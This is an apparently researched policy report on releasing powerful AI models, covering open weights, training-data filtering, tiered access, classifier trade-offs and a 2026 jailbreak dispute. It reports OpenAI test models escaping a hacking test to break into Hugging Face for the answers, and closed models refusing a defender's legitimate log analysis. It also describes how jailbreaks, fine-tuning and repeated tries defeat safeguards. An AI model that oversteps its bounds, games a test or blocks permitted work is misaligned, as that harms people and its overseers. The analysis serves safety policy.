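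The online essay *Marginal risk is BS* argues more bluntly that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk should be at least about a tenth. If the total is unacceptable, a tenth of it is not negligible. This confuses a developer's average share of the risk with the risk its release adds, since the tenth developer to release much the same model may add almost nothing. But the essay's argument is a good one against all ten using the excuse that their own release adds little. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets a fatal disease after working at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

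The proposed remedies mostly try to make developers account for total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* asks developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about what contributes to the risk, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. In its policy, OpenAI promised to announce any relaxation of its safeguards and to stay more protective than the developer it was responding to. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards in response to another developer, it would also press the US government to act on the overall risk.

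Reporting two figures for every release would be an easy improvement. In the example, the sixth developer would report $25 million against the previous model and $300 million a year against the fixed baseline. The developer could use the smaller figure to decide whether withholding its model would achieve anything, and a government could use the larger one to decide whether the industry as a whole needs limits. Someone would still have to set and enforce those limits, which no single company can do.

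### Has the predicted harm appeared?

Estimates of this kind are predictions, and in late 2026 people could begin to check them against events. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the alarm about open-weight hacking models had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert also said that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been released as an open-weight model in April.

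A surge of reports of serious software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", followed. The worst was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. They had gone unnoticed for years and could let a stranger take control of a server. OpenAI said that leading AI models had found them before attackers did (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*). PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and site operators around the world took services offline. Those shutdowns were precautions and did not show that anyone had hacked the sites (Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*). The lost service was still a real harm, which the formula leaves out.

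Attackers also exploited the flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts from 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity shortly after them. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. A week later, the known damage was serious but small for a flaw in most of the web. It included 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) attributes that breach to hackers linked to China.

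These events are good evidence about AI in general. AI can now find severe flaws that people had missed for years, and faster than many organisations can install fixes. But the number of reported flaws is a poor measure of harm, because each report is a chance to fix a flaw, and a surge in reports could leave software safer a year later.

There is much less evidence about open-weight models. They can clearly help build attacks. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. As Lambert notes, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site, and finding the flaw is only one of several steps. It is unclear whether the PHP2Shell attackers used AI at all, let alone an open-weight model. The surge followed both the closed models of April and GLM-5.3, so its timing doesn't show which of them, if any, contributed.

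The lack of known cases is also less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model, because nobody can monitor what criminals do with a model on their own computers.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, from the end of October, Lambert (2026) still mostly stood by the earlier view, but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Lambert now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software, but not a collapse of public infrastructure. The article also collects earlier warnings, which differ a good deal. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, while Anthropic had said that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". A few months without a collapse are stronger evidence against Wiblin's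 prediction than against Anthropic's.

They are less informative about Lambert's claim that an open release in April would have been fine. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had spent about five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done any of that work. Many serious flaws remained in October even after the head start, so there were probably more to exploit in April.

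## Deciding whether to publish the weights

After estimating how much a release would add to existing risk, a developer has to decide how much access to the model to give. Publishing the weights is the hardest choice to correct. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, so it may never learn that its estimate was wrong. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

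People also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users who fine-tuned a model for harmless purposes made it less safe, and standard tests often didn't detect the change.

A developer should want stronger evidence of safety before it publishes weights than before it opens a hosted service, because it can start a hosted service cautiously and adjust it. Many models are still worth publishing, since most can't do much harm and people gain a lot from having the weights.

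### What people gain from the weights

The clearest benefit of publishing the weights is independent research. Researchers have to alter a model to find out whether fine-tuning can undo a safeguard, and they have to look inside it to find out how it stores information. Developers of hosted models rarely let outsiders do either.

Besides privacy, businesses care about price. Several providers can offer the same open-weight model, so they have to compete. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) quotes Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, who thinks Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

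Published weights also protect users from losing a model they depend on. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns. Neither a government nor a developer can withdraw a copy on a customer's own machines, which is also why releasing a dangerous model is so serious.

Nobody has measured the value of publishing model weights. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and had to reason by analogy, for example from an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. That estimate is a loose guide to the value of AI models in general, and it doesn't help a developer much in deciding whether to publish the weights of one more model.

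### When closed models refused to help a defender

Some defenders need open weights because closed services refuse their requests. The best-documented case comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

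The security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

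*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The attack also came from closed models. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the usual classifiers to measure their full ability.

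This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle attack code, but weaker evidence that they need published weights, because trusted access could meet much of the same need. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack. If it had done so earlier, the team might not have had to search for a model. But to have access in time, an organisation has to apply before an attack, and small organisations that don't expect one probably won't. Trusted access also usually means sending the evidence, including credentials, to another company.

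Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and only advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run privately. The case also can't show that GLM-5.2 did more good than harm overall, since attackers could download it just as easily.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

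*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to think about whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders, and its argument also applies to weights. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The same is true of defenders, but for them to benefit, someone must also work on a countermeasure, a good one must be possible, and it must reach the people at risk.

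Computer security researchers have long published flaws so that someone fixes them. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that the same policy suits AI, because publishing flaws works only where a fix is possible and spreads easily.

Software usually meets those conditions. A maintainer can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines, and the model that found the flaw can help write the patch. But defenders still need a head start, as the PHP2Shell attacks showed. In software, openness probably favours defenders over the long run, but it can favour attackers for weeks or months after a big jump in AI ability.

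Defence is much harder in biology, because nobody can patch the human body and a vaccine takes far longer to develop, make and distribute than a software update. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that the voluntary 30-day delay before release offered by an American executive order of June 2026 is useful for software but "a poor proxy for biological readiness". The most promising quick defence is for companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders for dangerous sequences. Trump and colleagues cite work in which AI-designed proteins strained this screening and early warning helped the screeners strengthen their tools. Strengthening the tools took preparation, and screening protects only against people who buy from companies that do it.

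Fake intimate images are even worse, because they don't exploit a flaw that someone could fix. A woman can't use an image model to protect herself from someone else's copy of it. Better detection doesn't help her much either, since a picture can humiliate her even when everyone knows it is fake. The useful defences are removing the pictures and shutting down the services that make them, and publishing the weights makes neither easier.

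A general-purpose model can raise several of these problems at once. If a developer publishes a model to help people secure software, it also publishes any information the model contains about biological viruses, unless the developer can leave that information out.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A language model can't easily give out information it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch, some with documents on dual-use biology and some without. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

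The team's software searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the software kept them without further checks. In the strictest version, it discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small AI classifier read the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

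O'Brien's team measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. A known weakness of the set is that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and ran a version that scored each answer separately. On this harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability.

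Filtering's bigger advantage was that it was harder to undo. The team compared it with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking worked about as well at first, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered model.

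However, that amount of fine-tuning costs only about $50 in computing per run, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is collecting good training material, since the biology texts and similar datasets they used cost over $200,000 to create. This is plausible for a lone amateur, but the obstacle would not hold back a government, and it stops mattering once somebody shares the dataset or the retrained model.

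Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using harmful information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien's team gave models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The team argues that a person who can find the right document doesn't need the model. That is only partly true, because a novice may find a paper and not understand it. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, much of the gain in biology came from letting the model search the web.

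The method also works much better against some dangers than others. O'Brien's team suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to remove it would probably ruin the model for most customers. A developer could train an image model without nudes, but pornography is easy to find and hobbyists already share thousands of fine-tuned image models, so someone would soon restore the ability to generate it.

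### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The best-known use of filtering outside language models is in Evo 2, a DNA model. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the developers trained it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the paired chemical units that make up a genome. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to BioNews, the finished model produced only random DNA when prompted for viruses that infect humans.

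Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, then tried to restore the ability. They fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses but held one species out, to see whether the model would learn about it from its relatives. They ran this test on one type of human papillomavirus and on a herpes virus. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted the missing species' DNA as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training.

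The model learned far less about more distant relatives. When the researchers held out a whole genus, the next level up in biological classification, 1,000 training steps reduced the model's prediction error by only about 20% in one virus family. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker therefore needs data from fairly close relatives of the virus, although scientists have already published a great deal of such data.

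Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict how mutations affect human viruses. They measured the correlation between its predicted rankings and the measured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Fine-tuning for 29 chip-hours raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but approaches the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. The experiment is good evidence that someone can undo the filter, but it does little to show that the resulting model would be dangerous.

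It also lacked a comparison, since nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, made such a comparison by training protein models of the ESM-2 design with and without viral data. In their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation for mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly affected other proteins. Most of the loss was among retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions barely changed for the family that includes influenza, one of the viruses people worry about most.

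Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. The largest model needed three to six times as much computing as one about a fifth its size, and Maiwald and colleagues think this increase could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But if the cost keeps rising roughly in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would still cost under $10,000. This is a crude extrapolation from small models, and it assumes the attacker has the data.

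They also found, more hopefully, that the models needed data from a virus family to perform well on it. Restricting access to data on a few dangerous families might therefore protect against people who want to fine-tune a published model. For biological models, this may be more useful than filtering the model alone, but it would not help with sequences that are already public.

### Training that resists tampering

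Other methods are intended to make a finished model hard to alter, and Özcan and colleagues describe three. Machine unlearning is meant to erase particular knowledge after training. Tampering Attack Resistance adds layers of defence designed to survive attempts to remove them. Deep-Lock encrypts the weights so that only people with a key can modify the model.

None of these methods can yet justify a risky release. O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The team didn't test Tampering Attack Resistance because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. They also tried teaching their models false facts about biological threats, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test.

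A newer approach, which Maiwald and colleagues summarise, confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. A single training run can then produce one model for the public and another for trusted users that keeps the dangerous ability. This would suit a developer who wants to give vaccine researchers that ability without giving it to everyone. Researchers have tried the approach only on fairly small models, and as of October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues still called robust safeguards for open-weight models "an unsolved problem".

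### The dispute over Chinese models

Because there is no reliable technical fix, people now argue about who should be allowed to publish weights. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Forlini describes as free to download and comparable to the best American models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. K3's test results were modest, so it gave little reason for alarm about hacking, but its successor, K3.1 Pro, gave more.

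American companies objected in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. They include Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google, Hugging Face and OpenAI, which signed a few days later, so the dispute was not simply between open and closed developers. The signatories argue that open weights spread the gains from AI, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They admit that the risks are "real and distinct" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition.

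The signatories' strongest point is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. OpenAI's escaped test models had just failed this way, and Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. The signatories are less convincing when they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A developer can act on demonstrated harm if it hosts the model, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published.

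They also compare open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison holds for finding problems but not for fixing them. Most software users want security updates and install them eventually, whereas a criminal with an open-weight model has no reason to install a better safeguard.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He preferred limits on chip exports to China, action against companies that train models on the output of American models, and stronger safety tests for all models. He also doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". He is right to reject the signatories' general claim, because the balance between attack and defense differs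 so much between software and biology.

Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Forlini notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, that Replit benefits from cheap models, and that OpenAI may fear government control over what it can sell. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free competitors hurt its business. That interest makes its opposition to a ban more credible and its doubts about open models less credible.

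A ban on Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey it. American companies would stop using the models, including for defence, while criminals could keep using the copies they had or download new ones from abroad. A ban might slow a model's spread a little by removing it from American hosts. At the end of July, the ban was only a reported possibility, and the administration was close to finishing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. Chinese developers have kept publishing weights since then, including those of K3.1 Pro.

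### An argument for accepting the risk

Some people would tolerate even a fairly dangerous open release because their greater worry is that far more capable AI will one day escape human control. They think open weights reduce that risk by letting researchers outside the big companies study how models work and showing the public what AI can do.

COVID-19 killed perhaps 30 million people, so if releasing a model's weights raised the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point, it would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year. The argument for release is that it could save more lives by slightly reducing the chance of losing control of AI. On this view, withholding weights matters most once models are capable enough to greatly speed up weapons research or AI development, or to copy themselves and survive without human help.

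This reasoning is coherent, but nobody knows how to measure the benefit, while the harm can be roughly estimated. Publishing would also have less benefit if companies gave outside researchers deeper access to their hosted models, which would be much safer. And a company that published a model that can help amateurs make biological weapons would be risking the lives of people who had no say. The argument is a better reason to demand research access than to publish such a model.

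### A scheme with several tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose opening each model only as far as its developer can show is safe. Anyone could still download most models. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

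The scheme needs thresholds that outsiders can check. Özcan and colleagues want government institutes, such as the UK's, to develop the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields like biosecurity. Developers currently judge themselves by different standards, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, published Llama 4's weights in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety policy.

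Vetted downloads are the weakest tier. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it on 4chan. A leak of health data seriously wrongs the people whose records are exposed, but anyone who finds a leaked model can keep getting help from it. A sandbox is safer and would satisfy many researchers. However, it needs funding, and it doesn't help a business that wants to run a model privately.

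### A sequence for deciding

A developer can take the decision in six steps. It should start before training, because filtering the data afterwards means training the model again.

1. State who needs the weights and why a hosted service or a sandbox would not do. If nobody does, there is little reason to take a permanent risk.
2. Decide what to leave out of the training data. This makes most sense for specialised biology and least for hacking.
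3. Run worst-case fine-tuning on the finished model. The testers should also give it web search and relevant documents, since filtered models can use both.
4. Compare the result with models that people can already download, and also with a fixed limit on acceptable harm.
5. Ask what defenders could do about each kind of harm, and how long they would need. If they can use the time, start with a hosted release. The open-weight equivalent will probably follow in four to seven months anyway, at least for hacking, so the work has to begin at once.
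6. Choose the most open tier that the evidence supports, and publish the test results with the weights.

Some findings should stop a release, or at least postpone it.

| Finding | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| After worst-case fine-tuning, the model gives amateurs substantial help towards a weapon that could kill thousands, beyond what any downloadable model gives | The added harm could be enormous, and biology has no quick patch |
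| The tests can't rule out such help | If a later test gives bad news, the developer can't withdraw the model |
| The case for safety depends on refusals, a classifier or the licence | Users can remove or ignore all of them |
| The filtered model is safe only until someone fine-tunes it or gives it the missing documents | Both are cheap, and one person can share the result with everyone |
| The model finds serious flaws in common software that maintainers haven't yet had time to fix | Attackers would get the same list of targets as defenders |

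The finding about software flaws calls for delaying publication rather than refusing it permanently. Trump and colleagues recommend that whoever imposes a delay write down at the start what caused it, what evidence would end it and who will decide. For software, the evidence might be that maintainers have fixed the worst flaws and most users have installed the fixes. If a developer only sets a date, it may arrive before defenders are ready.

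## Releasing a hosted model with some abilities held back

A developer that hosts its own model can let everyone use it for most purposes and reserve the most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its Mythos models. This is the best-documented attempt so far, partly because the US government interrupted it three days after the launch.

### Project Glasswing

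In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from everyone else. These partners in Project Glasswing used the model to search their own software for flaws. On 2 June, the company announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them based on how many people a major attack on their software could affect, which it estimates could be more than 100 million for most partners.

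Choosing partners by reach works well for flaws in shared software, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. It does much less for a hospital whose booking system nobody else uses. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and 200 partners are at most one in a thousand of that group. Adding partners would not solve everything, because the current ones already find flaws faster than people can check and repair them.

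Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that a general release would need safeguards that were both strong and precise enough, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later, it released a Mythos-class model to the public with safeguards that were strong but, by its own account, still imprecise.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has safety classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

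Anthropic can lift Mythos 5's safeguards for one field at a time. It gave the Glasswing partners the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned a separate programme that would give a small number of biomedical researchers the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones in place.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the cybersecurity classifiers sort requests. Some are clearly safe, and some are clearly dangerous, such as a request to combine several exploits into an attack. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find flaws in a program, which could come from its maintainer or from a thief. The classifiers block the dangerous and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these probably harmless blocked requests the safety margin, which it made much wider for Fable 5 than for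 any earlier model.

The margin catches some dangerous requests that look safer than they are. It also makes many jailbreaks less useful, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because they unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks before the launch, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, which is a warning because a strongly motivated attacker would keep trying for longer. Anthropic thinks nobody can completely prevent such jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

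Some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, so Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses and traffic through other companies' platforms. It promises not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers that can't let an outside company keep their data for a month can't use these models.

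### What false alarms cost

When harmful requests are rare, most of what a classifier flags will be harmless, even if the classifier is very good. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 990 harmful sessions and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

These rates are invented, although Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The next table compares them with a looser setting, which is also invented.

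| Setting | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

The strict setting catches 40 more harmful sessions and flags 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra catch. If a needless flag costs the user $2 in worse answers, each extra catch costs about $2,000. That is cheap if one harmful session in a hundred leads to a million-dollar theft, but expensive if nearly all harmful sessions come from curious people who would have done nothing with the answer.

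Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them is less disruptive for legitimate users, because the weaker model's answer is often good enough. But an attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each session has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing an account after its third flag would cut this to about 3% per account. But a harmless user who is wrongly flagged in 5% of sessions would reach three flags after about 60 sessions on average. A developer therefore can't safely close accounts by counting flags alone. A person or an automated system has to examine the records, and this is the strongest argument for keeping them.

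### Who bears the cost, and who passes the vetting

The 5% figure is an average, so some users may be affected far more often and others may never notice the safeguards. If security workers, biologists and chemists accounted for 5% of sessions, and the classifiers flagged all of those and nothing else, the average would still be 5%. Real use is less extreme, but when Fable 5 launched, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would mostly have been using an older model.

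Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer needless reroutes over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. She gave no clear timeline for a standard trusted-access programme.

Vetting tends to favour large organisations, which have staff to handle an application, security that can meet the requirements of the model's developer, and names the developer already knows. Someone who maintains a widely used program alone may have none of these. Glasswing's focus on how many people depend on the software partly corrects for this, and Anthropic says it will prioritise maintainers of critical open-source software. Anthropic also sells a public scanning product that runs on weaker models.

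A developer also has a good reason to keep the list of partners short, because each one might let a criminal use its access. If the chance of that is 0.1% per partner per year, 200 partners would lead to one case every five years on average, and 200,000 partners would lead to 200 cases a year. The developer can close a misused account, but by then the criminal may have found what they wanted.

### OpenAI's version, and the current models

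OpenAI divides access in a similar way. Axios reported in June that the company gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. Individual researchers can apparently get access, whereas Glasswing began with organisations.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although it had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in the company's policy. At first, only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So both companies now sell a powerful general model to the public and reserve its most dangerous skills for approved users.

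Anthropic introduced newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November, and OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6.2 Astra. By November, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro rivaled the original Mythos 5 at hacking. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and the first openly downloadable one appeared after five months.

### The June 2026 dispute

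At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own employees who were foreign nationals. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user.

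Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. These controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

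The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If this is right, the marginal risk of the bypass was close to zero, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

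Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it had some outside support. It had asked Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, to assess the Amazon report. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports Moussouris's view that the flaws were either already publicly known or planted by the researchers. Moussouris also argued that removing the behaviour would make the models worse at repairing software. Moussouris was not neutral either, having signed an open letter against the controls.

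That letter appeared on 14 June. SC Media reported that a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, wrote it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. When iTnews described the letter, 42 people had signed it, including security chiefs, executives and researchers at companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia. It later had more than 100 signatures.

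The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models can find flaws and write working exploits. But they argued that other models can too, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the Chinese government probably had better ones in private. They thought the controls took the best tools from defenders without hindering attackers. They disagreed about whether to regulate AI, but agreed that any controls should rest on scientific evaluation and a transparent, democratic process.

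The letter's argument is strongest for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted, and weaker for Fable 5. If almost any model could do what the Amazon report described, defenders lost little on those tasks when they lost Fable. They still lost the model's general programming skill, which matters for repairing software.

The government has not published its side of the argument, but there is a reasonable case for acting. A bypass that appears within three days of launch could be a sign of larger weaknesses in the safeguards, even if it unlocks little itself. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep that ability from the public. That risk justified urgently retesting the safeguards, but it does not explain a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could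 have used the same bypass.

Anthropic objected more broadly to the precedent. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling every model with one would, in the company's view, halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic did say that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), an 18 June congressional letter to Lutnick, also raised questions about this apparently new use of export law.

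The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

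The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic has not said how many more. If Anthropic's analysis is correct, the classifier blocks something that was never dangerous and that other models still do, so users put up with the extra flags for very little protection. Anthropic may have had to add the classifier to get the model back on sale.

### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

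Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could cause serious harm. The right-hand column applies them to the Amazon bypass.

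| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | It gives even experts much more than existing tools do | Very low, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low. It worked on several flaws, but for one narrow kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works at the first or second try, with little skill | Fairly low. Moussouris describes a manual process with several steps |
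| Discoverability | Anyone can find it online | Low while only a few people had the report, and higher once accounts of it spread |

The bypass was minor on these scores, and Anthropic also classes it as minor. The score for ease of weaponisation is the least certain, because nobody seems to have tried to turn the output into a real attack.

The proposal leaves open how to combine the four scores. Adding them would be a mistake, because a famous jailbreak that anyone can use would get a high total even if it gave users no new capabilities, and it might outrank a difficult, secret one that helps experts attack power grids. Multiplying would be better, since a capability gain of zero would make the whole score zero. Capability gain also depends on what other models can do, so the same jailbreak will score lower every few months as rival models catch up.

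Developers can use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. Anthropic says it will begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, and it has set up a scheme for researchers to report jailbreaks. But the scores alone would not have settled the June dispute. The developer would presumably have calculated them first, and a government that distrusts the developer's safeguards has little reason to trust its scoring. Someone independent would have to check the capability gain, ideally by giving the same tasks to other models, as Anthropic did.

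### Who now decides on a release

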